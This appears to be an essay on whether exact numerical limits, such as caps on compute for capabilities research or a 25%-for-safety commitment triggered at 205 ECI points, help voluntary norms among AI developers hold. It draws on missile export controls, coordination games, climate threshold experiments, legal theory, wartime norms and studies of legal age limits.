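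The most useful figures for AI come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding that seven governments announced in 1987 and many others have since joined. Its members agree to a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. No treaty binds them, and range and payload are continuous scales, so this is a voluntary threshold norm that has lasted for decades. Exporters do build missiles that fall just short of the thresholds. Russia, for example, offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The buyer gets almost everything the limit was supposed to deny, but the seller has still designed the missile to stay within it. American law also supports the norm by providing for sanctions against foreign companies that trade in missiles above the thresholds, which the United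 States can impose alone. Norms among AI developers lack this support.

For AI, the lawyer suggests thresholds for autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception. These are only illustrations, and each would need its own number to be as exact as 300 km. If nobody sets those numbers, the lawyer expects policymakers to default to whatever is easiest to measure, probably compute, and companies' lawyers to find loopholes.

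### How a single verdict helps

None of this answers the argument that numerical limits break down when two witnesses make separate estimates and neither wants to punish alone. The most promising answer is to give both witnesses the same verdict.

Suppose an auditor regularly declares each company "over" or "within" the 50% cap on capabilities research. As before, each witness will impose sanctions only if at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If both have said they will follow the auditor, each can be almost certain that the other will impose sanctions after an "over" and hold back after a "within". Each witness's confidence that the other will act then jumps from near zero to near 100%, a bigger jump than the one from 6% to 79% that protected the ban on chemical weapons. The result would be the same if the cap were 47%.

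The witnesses can coordinate even if the auditor makes mistakes. If a company uses 50.5% and the auditor measures 49.5%, both witnesses hold back, so neither acts alone. Measurement is as noisy as before, but neither witness has to guess any longer how the other judged the case.

However, publishing a verdict doesn't make anyone follow it. If each witness expects the other to ignore the auditor, both do best to ignore the auditor. People need a reason to expect that others will respond, such as public promises made in advance or a first breach that many people visibly punish.

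Pachocki, of OpenAI, has suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own figures. A common scale would let outsiders compare the labs, but they would still need someone to confirm each lab's figures.

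### When witnesses trust their own estimates

In the game, it doesn't matter that an employee who has seen the company's internal records still remembers them after an auditor publishes a verdict. The witnesses care only about matching each other, so a private estimate is useful only as a clue to what the other will do, and a verdict that both have promised to follow is a much better clue.

But real people also care whether the accused is guilty. Suppose each witness's estimate can be wrong by up to five points, and anyone whose estimate is below 45% will refuse to punish the company, whatever the auditor declares. A witness whose estimate is exactly 45% might otherwise be willing to punish after an "over" verdict. But if the witnesses have learned nothing about the true figure from the verdict, there is an even chance that the other witness's estimate is below 45%, in which case the other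 will refuse. Punishing is then too risky, so this witness refuses as well. The same reasoning leads witnesses with higher and higher estimates to refuse, just as leniency spread upwards from the cap, until nobody acts on the auditor's verdict.

An auditor whom everyone knows to be accurate can prevent this. Suppose the published figure is 50.5% and everyone accepts that it is within one point of the truth, so the true share must be between 49.5% and 51.5%. A witness who estimated 45% then knows that their own error was close to the maximum, and that there is only about a 2.5% chance that the other witness made an even lower estimate. They can be confident that the other will act, so refusal never starts to spread.

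The objection therefore holds when witnesses distrust the auditor or know more than the auditor does. This is a real danger in AI companies, where some of the most important witnesses are employees with better access to the records than an outsider might get. A single verdict works best for people who have little information of their own, such as customers and journalists.

Leaving less room for disagreement also helps. The OECD blog post recommends starting with conduct that is clearly acceptable and conduct that is clearly not, then working through specific cases until the grey area between them is negligible. The developer would then have to prove that its system stays on the acceptable side, as a nuclear plant's operator must prove that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before starting the plant. A witness with a borderline estimate would need to be sure only that the company had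 failed to prove this, not that it had crossed the line.

### Experiments with a known and an uncertain danger

Economists have tested how much an exact threshold helps people cooperate, although the threshold in their experiments marked a danger, not a norm. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of students play countries trying to avoid a climate catastrophe. According to Climate Central, 400 students played for real money. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did little harm to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

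In a second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, so a group needed many of the expensive ones. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

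| Threshold (chips) | What happened in the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | One reduced the risk by 7%, and the others not at all | 18% |

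Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, and the others have contributed their share, one more chip reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer (10% of €15), so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips, the reduction is only 5 percentage points, worth €0.75, and a selfish player won't buy the chip. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range exceeds 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

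In these games nobody had to enforce anything. Barrett and Dannenberg compare catastrophe to a punishment by Mother Nature, which comes automatically and falls on the whole group. But a developer that goes to 51% when the agreed cap is 50% faces no penalty unless people decide to react. The uncertainty is also different, because people who set a cap know exactly where it is but may not know how much compute a company has used or how others will respond.

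The nearest equivalent in a norm is uncertainty about what level will trigger a response. If a developer is sure to lose a major customer as soon as it exceeds a 50% cap, even one point over is very expensive. If the customer is equally likely to leave at any level between 50% and 70%, each extra point adds only a 5% risk of losing them, and the developer may well take that risk. An exact cap helps here only if the response is just as definite.

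The experiment also suggests that agreeing on a number is not enough to make it hold. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, a group that contributed 160 chips would have been completely safe, and any student could have proposed that number. Students proposed targets and made pledges, but each did better by giving less, and nearly half gave less than they had pledged. But they played for real only once, anonymously, and could not punish anyone, while AI developers deal with one another for years and have reputations to protect. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold isn't enough, people need other ways to enforce cooperation, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

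AI may have a danger threshold of its own, a level of capability beyond which people lose control, but nobody knows where it is. Fear of it alone may therefore not be enough to hold developers back, though it would probably have some effect. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. An agreed limit would give developers a definite place to stop, but people would have to punish those who crossed it themselves.

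### A quarter of compute by 205 points

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes exactly this sort of line. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many tests of AI models into a single scale. By the time models reach 205 points, developers would spend a quarter of their compute on safety, and the share would rise as models became more capable. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so the trigger was 31 points away.

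The 25% comes from nuclear power. ptd estimates that safety often makes up at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and takes the midpoint.

ptd derives the 205 from the damage done by two disasters. It puts the cost of Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the cost of the most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, because five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete. Chernobyl cost about 156 times as much as the midpoint of the estimate for the hack, which is 7.3 doublings, or about 36 points. Adding 36 to 169 gives 205.

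ptd admits that the assumption about danger is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it. If danger doubled every three points, the same calculation would give 191, and if it doubled every ten, 242. It is also hard to see why the cost of building a reactor should determine how an AI company divides its chips. For Segerie, none of this would be fatal, since a threshold can work without a good derivation. But supporters might do better to defend 25% and 205 as conventions. If they rest their case on Chernobyl, anyone who finds a mistake in the calculation has an excuse to reopen the agreement.

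ptd calls the proposal a middle-ground demand that companies might really accept, and concedes that it is not enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that AI will match top human experts at about 210 points, only five points after the trigger. The group's own plans are much stricter. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also has a 25% minimum for safety, but combines it with a 70% minimum for serving customers, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. A figure that keeps turning up in different proposals might become a focal point, but "25% for safety" would have to mean the same thing each time.

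Epoch publishes its scores, so there is already something like a single verdict on whether a model has reached the trigger. But Epoch can change how it calculates the scores, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes. The new scores also depend on how Epoch treats perfect results, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). A model could therefore cross 205 without changing. Developers could avoid this by naming a particular version of the index in their commitment. They would also have to let someone test models that they keep for internal use, or a company could stay under the trigger by not releasing its best model.

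There is no public measure of the 25% yet. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, through a channel that penalizes false reports, such as their financial disclosures. An independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to research that does little for capabilities. To raise that 4% to 25%, it would have to move 21% of its compute, more than it uses for all its customers. Noticing that such a company had done nothing would not require a precise audit, but telling 24% from 26% would. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

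Auditors would also need to agree on what counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way, even if they disagree about how much a project advances capabilities. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than exempt a harmful one. This makes the classification less accurate in some cases but makes it easier for everyone to agree.

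Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, the lab loses little by committing a fixed share to safety research before anyone knows how useful that research will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception may be common, since the two kinds of work can overlap.

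Finally, developers would have to decide in advance what happens if a model reaches 205 while its developer is spending only 22% on safety. They might promise not to start another large training run until the share reached 25%. Employees and customers could then check whether the company had started one, without having to agree on how serious the three-point shortfall was.

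## The view that precision is overrated or does harm

Many countries treat people as tax residents once they have spent 183 days there in a year, so some wealthy people leave after 182. Some critics of exact limits expect AI developers to behave the same way. A lab that would otherwise use 35% of its compute for capabilities research might treat a 50% cap as permission to use 49.9%. Other critics think exact wording makes little difference, because a developer's conduct depends mainly on its interests, its habits and whether anyone is watching.

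### Staying just inside the line

The lawyer who criticised outcome-based bans on AGI sees the same behaviour in multinational companies. They reduce their taxes right up to the line between legal avoidance and criminal evasion. Their audited books prove that they stayed within the law, even when their arrangements clearly defeat its purpose.

How much this matters depends on what the number is for. A driver who does 64 mph where the limit is 65 is driving at a speed the authorities accept. But a cap on capabilities research is a proxy for whether developers understand their models before they build stronger ones, which is harder to measure. A lab could stay under the cap and progress as fast as before by making its experiments more efficient. It could also get around a limit based on perplexity by training a model to do worse on the test.

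A lawyer in Tokyo thinks that vaguer lines can prevent this. In the lawyer's experience, Japan's tax authority is far more likely than Western ones to penalize companies for going right up to the line. It keeps some lines ambiguous and decides case by case when a breach of the law's spirit counts as a breach of the law. It also publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but does not consider itself bound by an answer that someone exploits in bad faith. The lawyer concedes that such a system could become corrupt or unstable, and credits the officials' professionalism for preventing that. This is one practitioner's impression, but it illustrates what the critics would prefer to an exact number.

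### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call an exact limit a rule and a vague one a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is set. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 mph, has its content set before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver was going too fast.

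Somebody has to work out what speed is safe under either a rule or a standard. Lawmakers do it once when they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves each driver to guess and a court to work it out again whenever a case comes up. A rule therefore usually takes less work overall when the same situation arises often, and a standard takes less when situations are rare or vary widely.

Frontier AI involves both rare decisions and frequent ones. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each new model may be dangerous in a different way, so fixing years in advance how long developers should test them might waste effort. But every lab decides every day which projects get its chips, and a rule suits decisions made that often.

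People often complain that rules are crude because they forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and whether its content is set before or after people act are separate matters. A rule can have dozens of exceptions, and a court applying a standard can look at a single fact. Someone who thinks a flat 50% cap is too crude could therefore ask for a more detailed rule, such as a lower cap for the company with the strongest model. But each exception gives opportunists a chance to pretend they qualify for it.

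Standards have a similar weakness. What counts as a reasonable safety effort depends partly on its cost, and a lab knows its own costs far better than outsiders do. If it says that another month of testing would ruin it, they will struggle to prove otherwise. Under a rule that requires 30 days of testing, whether the lab has complied doesn't depend on its costs.

### When a vague line makes people careful

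The economic case for vagueness is that people who aren't sure where the line is may keep well away from it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined when this is true. Their working paper became *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

Suppose x measures how far someone goes in a risky direction, such as how much a railway lets its engines' sparks endanger nearby fields. Going further brings the railway a benefit, B(x), and costs other people L(x). A court will decide afterwards how much risk was too much, so the railway knows only the probability, F(x), that the court will hold it liable. If a liable railway has to pay for all the harm, it can expect to end up with

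B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Uncertainty affects the railway in two opposite ways. It might escape liability, so it bears only part of the cost of taking more risk, which encourages it to go too far. But taking slightly less risk also makes it less likely to have to pay anything at all, which encourages it to be too careful. At the level of risk that is best for society, the balance between the two is

(1 − F)L′ − F′L,

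where L′ is the harm from one more unit of risk and F′ is the resulting increase in the chance of liability. If the result is positive, the railway takes too much risk, and if it is negative, too little.

A simplified AI example shows why the amount of uncertainty matters. Suppose a developer gains $2 million from each percentage point of its compute that it uses for capabilities research, up to 60%, and nothing beyond that. If observers decide that it has used too much, it loses $50 million in business. The range where they might draw the line is always centered on 50%.

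| Where observers might draw the line | Expected penalty for one more point | What the developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | None up to 50%, then $50 million at once | 50% |
| Anywhere from 45% to 55% | $5 million within the range | 45% |
| Anywhere from 25% to 75% | $1 million within the range | 60% |

In the second row, each point above 45% gains the developer $2 million but adds a 10% chance of losing $50 million, an expected cost of $5 million. The developer therefore stops at 45%, and vagueness has made it more careful than an exact limit would. In the third row, each point adds only a 2% chance of that loss, an expected cost of $1 million, so the developer keeps going until it has nothing more to gain, even though it then has a 70% chance of being penalized.

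With these numbers, the developer becomes more careful as the range widens, up to 25 points. Beyond that, the developer goes straight to 60%. Vagueness therefore keeps developers cautious only if there is about the right amount of it. People could easily interpret "adequate time" or "a reasonable share" so differently that the vagueness makes developers less cautious.

A vague limit also needs a larger penalty than an exact one to deter a developer. If observers could cost the developer only $25 million, it would still respect an exact limit of 50%, because going to 60% would gain it only $20 million. But if the limit could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the developer would have to stop at 45% to be safe, giving up 15 points worth $30 million. It would rather go to 60% and accept the penalty. Penalties for breaking voluntary norms are often weak, so this is a serious problem for the case for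 vagueness.

The effect of a vague limit also depends on the penalty for a slight breach. Calfee and Craswell consider a court that makes violators pay only for the harm they did beyond what the standard allowed. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so people gain little by staying clear of the line, and uncertainty only encourages them to go too far. In the game between two witnesses, critics could more easily sustain a response that grew steadily with the offence than a sudden penalty at a line. But if the limit on AI developers is vague, such a response will not make them stay well clear of it, because the response starts from almost nothing.

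In their accident example, Calfee and Craswell also found that people tend to be too careful even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, unless the right level of risk is very close to zero. An acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe is presumably tiny, so a vague duty to keep it low may lead developers to take too little care.

Companies often prefer clear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* notes that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) explains that uncertainty hurts firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. In the second row of the table, for example, the developer would be better off with an exact cap of 46% than with a vague one centred on 50%. Campaigners might therefore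 get a stricter limit by offering an exact one. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on uncertain legal standards, also concludes that reducing uncertainty tends to make people comply more.

### Vagueness as an excuse

The developer in this example only calculates, but real people also want to think well of themselves. A vague limit may help them do that while they take what they want. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested a similar idea in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*.

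In *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, only 26% took it. In another version, they couldn't see what the other person would get, and the $6 option might have been better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never did, and 63% of all participants took the $6. Apparently, many people who seem generous when they know how their choice affects someone else are content not to find out.

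Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same title, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which suggests that people want an excuse for themselves and not only for an audience. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) chose not to know, though the share ranged from 16% to 73%. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, by Robbett, Walsh and Matthews, found that about two-thirds of the American partisans in its experiment avoided the information. When participants didn't know their partner's party, hiding the payoffs increased selfish choices by about 21 percentage points.

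A newer experiment casts doubt on the usual explanation. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had the same people make choices with and without hidden information. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, the chance to stay ignorant increased selfish choices by 12 points. About 17% were generous with full information but selfish when some was hidden, while 61% were generous both times. But the chance to stay ignorant also shifted choices by almost 13 points when participants divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain themselves. Some people may ignore information because they dislike hard choices or aren't paying attention.

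The effect does not appear everywhere either. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports that it was absent from a bribery experiment. One possible reason is that people disagree about how wrong it is to take a bribe in such a game, and those who see little wrong with it don't need an excuse. AI researchers who see nothing wrong with fast progress may not need one either.

These experiments are only indirect evidence against vague limits. The standard of fairness was clear, and participants' excuse was that they did not know the facts. A developer that has promised a "reasonable" share for safety can instead say it thought its share was reasonable, an excuse the experiments did not test. A developer with an exact cap can still claim not to know the facts if it does not measure its compute or lets capabilities research count as something else.

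The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for regular measurement than for exact limits. Grossman and Hua describe an earlier experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the information appeared by default. A lab could likewise send its directors a compute report every month by default.

### Standards without a court

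Voluntary norms have no court to settle what a standard means, and international law often lacks one too. Jeremy Greenstock, the United Kingdom's ambassador to the United Nations from 1998 to 2003, told the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq War that "in international law there is no Supreme Court". Six years after the invasion, lawyers still disagreed about whether it had been legal, and Greenstock said nobody could settle the matter definitively.

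If a lab says it tested a model for a reasonable time, its employees, customers and rivals each have to decide whether it did. Such vague wording makes the problem of the two witnesses worse. Two observers might disagree about how much compute a company used even when the cap is exactly 50%, but if the cap is a "reasonable" share, they might also disagree about whether the limit is 40% or 60%. An observer who thinks the company has gone too far will be even less sure that others agree, and so has more reason to keep quiet.

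Outside evaluators could do some of a court's work. Under Amodei's September plan, for example, they would judge whether a developer had taken "adequate time". If everyone had agreed to follow the evaluators, their verdict would help observers act together, as an auditor's would. Like the Japanese tax authority, the evaluators could also publish opinions on hypothetical projects but refuse to be bound by them if a developer exploited a loophole. As these opinions accumulated, the standard would become more exact, which is how courts often turn a standard into something like a rule.

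But a tax authority can demand a company's records and impose a penalty by itself. Evaluators depend on companies for access and can usually do little more than publish what they find. A vague standard gives them wide discretion, so a company that dislikes a verdict can say that the evaluators have changed their minds about what "adequate" means. If the standard were an exact number, the company would have to dispute the measurement.

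### Three rules in the Second World War

Some political scientists think this debate exaggerates the importance of wording. The best-known evidence comes from *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997), which compares three sets of limits that governments discussed between the world wars: on submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of poison gas.

Legro judged the strength of each norm by three features. Specificity is how clearly people understand what the norm forbids, and long lists of exceptions reduce it. Durability is how long the norm has existed and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it, for example by ratifying a treaty without special conditions. If norms work through their content and acceptance, the norm that is strongest by these measures should hold best in war.

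| | Specificity | Durability | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Submarines** | A submarine had to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop | Germany had broken similar rules in the First World War, but governments renewed them afterwards | Dozens of governments accepted the rules, including Germany's |
| **Gas** | A short ban on use, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate | Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s | Most major powers had ratified the ban, but the United States and Japan had not |
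| **Bombing** | No agreement on what counted as a military target | Air forces bombed cities in Spain and China in the 1930s | Lawyers drafted rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them |

By these measures, the submarine rules were the strongest, the ban on gas came second, and the limits on bombing were the weakest. But the submarine rules, the most exact of the three, were the first to fail, collapsing soon after the war began. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at first, but later bombed them on an enormous scale. Neither used gas against the other, although both had prepared for it.

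Legro found a better explanation in organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service tends to break limits on weapons that suit its preferred way of fighting and to respect limits on those that don't. The German navy's submariners had planned for a war on merchant shipping, while the British navy focused mainly on battleships and was slower to abandon the submarine rules. Britain's air force believed bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war. Gas did not fit the way either country's army wanted to fight.

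Culture may also help explain why accidents had different consequences. In August 1940, German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake, and the British air force, which already believed in bombing, attacked Berlin the next night. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from an American ship. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side started a gas war.

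In Legro's account, the norms still helped determine which weapons governments considered restraining at all. Governments gave no such attention to other horrible weapons, such as flamethrowers.

However, the effect of specificity is hard to isolate with only three norms and one war. The submarine rules were exact, but they were also unusually difficult and dangerous to obey. A submarine has little room for another ship's crew, and it is vulnerable when it surfaces to warn a merchant ship that may be armed. Perhaps the rules failed for these reasons and would have failed just as quickly if they had been vague. Schelling's followers could add that the norm that survived, "no gas", was the one with the simplest difference in kind.

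### What this means for developers

Legro's result suggests looking at what a lab's researchers believe their job is. Anthropic's 14-day promise would be easy to keep in a lab where safety teams normally get new models first. The promise would be just as exact in a lab where researchers compete to use the newest model within hours, but there it would go against everyone's habits, and people would look for ways round it.

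Precision also makes no difference when a developer gains more from breaking a norm than it loses to the penalty, or when nobody is willing to enforce the norm. In the earlier example, if the penalty falls below $20 million, the developer spends 60% whether the line is exact, slightly vague or very vague, because the last ten points are worth more to it than the penalty.

Being observed probably matters too, but the experiments on moral wiggle room give mixed evidence. Grossman and Hua report that people's willingness to stay ignorant can change when a third party might inform or punish them, but that the chance of being informed does not always deter them from staying ignorant. They also report that observers sometimes blame people less for harm they chose not to know about. If outsiders accept that a developer's leaders did not know about a breach, an employee who notices it may therefore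 have less effect on the developer than one might hope.

### The constructivist reply

Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what governments want, think that Legro's sort of explanation leaves out the most important effect of norms. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, had argued a year earlier that the non-use of gas could not be explained by fear of retaliation alone. The United States did not use it against the Japanese in the Second World War, even though there was no threat of retaliation in kind and gas would have offered a clear military advantage. They also list the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as cases in which armies did without it although their enemies could not have answered in kind. (In Vietnam, this means lethal gas, since American forces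 used tear gas there.)

These cases were meant to challenge theories of deterrence, but they also pose a problem for explanations based on organisational culture. If culture explains them all, the American, French and Soviet armed forces must each have disliked gas for decades, despite fighting very different wars. A constructivist would argue that the norm itself may have produced this dislike over time. An army that expects its government to forbid gas has little reason to train with it or build careers around it, and after twenty years its officers will say that gas doesn't suit their way of fighting.

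Constructivists also think of a norm's clarity as a matter of shared expectations rather than wording. According to *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, norms are stronger when collective expectations are clearer and when more of the important actors share them. Everyone may recognise an outrageous breach of a vague promise, while nobody may know whether others take an exact number seriously. A developer that publishes a cap of 50% has therefore made its wording exact, but its staff may still not be ashamed to exceed the cap.

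The taboo on poison gas had decades to shape how armies trained and what officers thought was normal. The developers' promises to slow down date only from autumn 2026, so for now a lab's existing habits probably affect its promises more than the other way around.

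## Whether an exact number changes judgement and conduct: legal age limits

A British shop may sell alcohol to someone on their eighteenth birthday but not the day before, though the customer has hardly changed. Parliament could have chosen another age, as Germany (16 for beer and wine) and the United States (21) did. If people still come to feel that selling to a 17-year-old is wrong and selling to an 18-year-old is fine, then one of several possible numbers can gain moral force. Supporters of numerical limits on AI are counting on this, but Schelling's argument gives some reason to doubt it.

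### Comparing cases on either side of a limit

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, test whether laws change people's judgement by comparing cases that differ in almost nothing but their legality. Without a law, people would presumably think much the same of selling alcohol to a customer aged 17 years and 11 months as to one aged 18 years and 1 month. If their opinion changes sharply between the two, the law is the likely cause. Asking only whether people disapprove of selling alcohol to children would not settle the question, because legislators may have banned such sales in response to that disapproval.

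The published study drew on about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. An earlier version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), gives detailed results for 1,248 people in the UK (197 students and two samples of the general population) and for 4,569 more in follow-up experiments. Participants read short stories about five legal limits. In one, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth known locally as a vandal, which makes the sale look doubtful even when it is legal. In another, a traveller brings cash into the country without declaring it. The characters always knew the limit and which side of it they were on. Each participant saw only one version of each story, mixed in with ten unrelated stories to hide the study's purpose.

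Participants could earn money for judging the norm correctly. In one method, they rated on a four-point scale how appropriate most people would find the behaviour. They could win £30 if their answer to a randomly chosen story matched the most common one. But they could have matched each other simply by calling everything legal appropriate and everything illegal inappropriate. To address this, the other method paid one group a flat fee for its own opinions, and a second group could win £30 by guessing the first group's most common answer. The two methods produced similar results, so participants were probably not just using the law to match each other.

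The table shows how many of the 375 people in the 2019 sample rated each behaviour as very or somewhat appropriate. The last column gives the smallest and largest drops in the average rating at the limit across the UK samples. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

| Behaviour and UK limit | Just inside the limit | Just outside | Drop in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
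| Sex with a younger person (16 years) | 70% at 16 years 1 month | 10% at 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth (18 years) | 52% at 18 years 1 month | 4% at 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash (€10,000) | 89% at €9,900 | 36% at €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking (0.08% blood alcohol) | 61% at 0.079% | 23% at 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
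| Speeding (70 mph) | 92% at 69 mph | 64% at 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Half of participants considered it appropriate to sell alcohol to the older customer, but almost none did when the customer was two months younger. People's own opinions changed as sharply as their beliefs about others. In the 2021 sample, 65% said they personally found the sale to the older customer appropriate, and fewer than 2% said so of the sale to the younger one.

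For the first three behaviours, participants' judgements seemed to depend only on whether the behaviour crossed the line. They judged a traveller who was €100 over the limit about as harshly as one who was €400 over (36% approved in both cases). They also approved of bringing in €9,900, just under the limit, about as often as €9,600 (89% and 87%). This is encouraging for a developer that uses 49.9% of its compute under a cap of 50%. But the story didn't suggest that the traveller had deliberately stayed just under the limit, which people might have judged more harshly.

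Participants judged drivers differently. Approval fell from 92% at 69 mph to 64% at 71 mph and 38% at 74 mph. Among the students, 96% approved of driving at 71 mph. The students' ratings showed no statistically significant break at the speed limit and only a weak one at the alcohol limit (p = .068).

### Why people are lenient with drivers

Differences in the legal penalty do not explain this. In the UK, someone who fails to declare cash faces a fine of up to £5,000, while a drunk driver can go to prison for six months and loses their licence for at least a year.

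Lane and colleagues think people react to what a breach reveals about someone's character. Suppose a shopkeeper earns £10 from selling a teenager some beer. Shopkeepers differ in how much money it would take to outweigh their guilt about the sale, and the amounts are evenly spread between £0 and £20. If the sale is legal, every shopkeeper whose amount is below £10 makes it, and their average is £5. If it is illegal and the expected fine is £4, only those below £6 sell, and their average is £3. Anyone who hears about one sale of each kind has reason to think worse of the shopkeeper who sold illegally, even if the two customers are almost the same age.

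In the full model, a conviction also goes on a criminal record, where strangers can learn of it. This alone makes people's opinion of a person drop at the line, even if there is no fine. The drop disappears if offenders are never caught. It shrinks if a conviction might result from an accident or a faulty measurement, because strangers can then conclude less from it.

To test this, the researchers asked 1,051 of the participants how accurately the police could measure each offence and whether the person could have avoided it. These participants considered speeding harder to measure, and more likely to happen by accident, than the three offences with large drops. Their answers about drink driving showed the same pattern, but less consistently. For every behaviour, the drop was larger among people who thought the offence was easy to measure or completely within the person's control, and most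 of these differences were statistically significant. There was less evidence that police leniency made a difference.

In a further experiment, 2,767 people guessed how likely the characters were to keep a promise to a friend, return extra change to a cashier or volunteer for a charity. Crossing a legal limit damaged a character's reputation for honesty and trustworthiness more than their reputation for altruism. A developer that exceeds a limit it set for itself has also broken its word, so it may lose more trust than someone who breaks a law they never agreed to.

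People can treat a speed limit as a rough guide in one country and a real boundary in another. In another experiment, 81% of the Chinese students approved of driving at 119 km/h where the limit was 120, but only 26% approved of driving at 121.

Who crosses the line may also matter little. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, repeated the experiment with more than 4,000 people in Florida and Texas, and again found that legal limits generally affected ratings strongly. In 11 of 12 stories, it made no significant difference whether the characters were black or white, or men or women. But unlike AI developers judging a rival, these participants had no stake in the outcome.

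### Numbers with no law behind them

Voluntary limits on AI are not backed by law, so the most relevant of these experiments is one that added unofficial limits to the stories. The 1,554 participants read, for example, about a petition to raise the speed limit to 75 mph, a campaign group that wanted a minimum age of 18½ for buying alcohol, or a panel of scientists who favoured a blood alcohol limit of 0.075%. In every story, the people proposing the limit said that it separated appropriate conduct from inappropriate conduct.

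The unofficial limits mostly had little effect. Lane and colleagues tested five stories with two methods and found no significant break at the unofficial limit in seven of the ten tests. Under one method, ratings dropped by 0.22 at the unofficial limit on cash, compared with 0.88 at the legal one. Under the other method, approval of speeding rose slightly beyond 75 mph, which makes no sense as a response to the petition. The break at the unofficial limit was about as large as the break at the legal one only in the drink-driving story, and only under one method.

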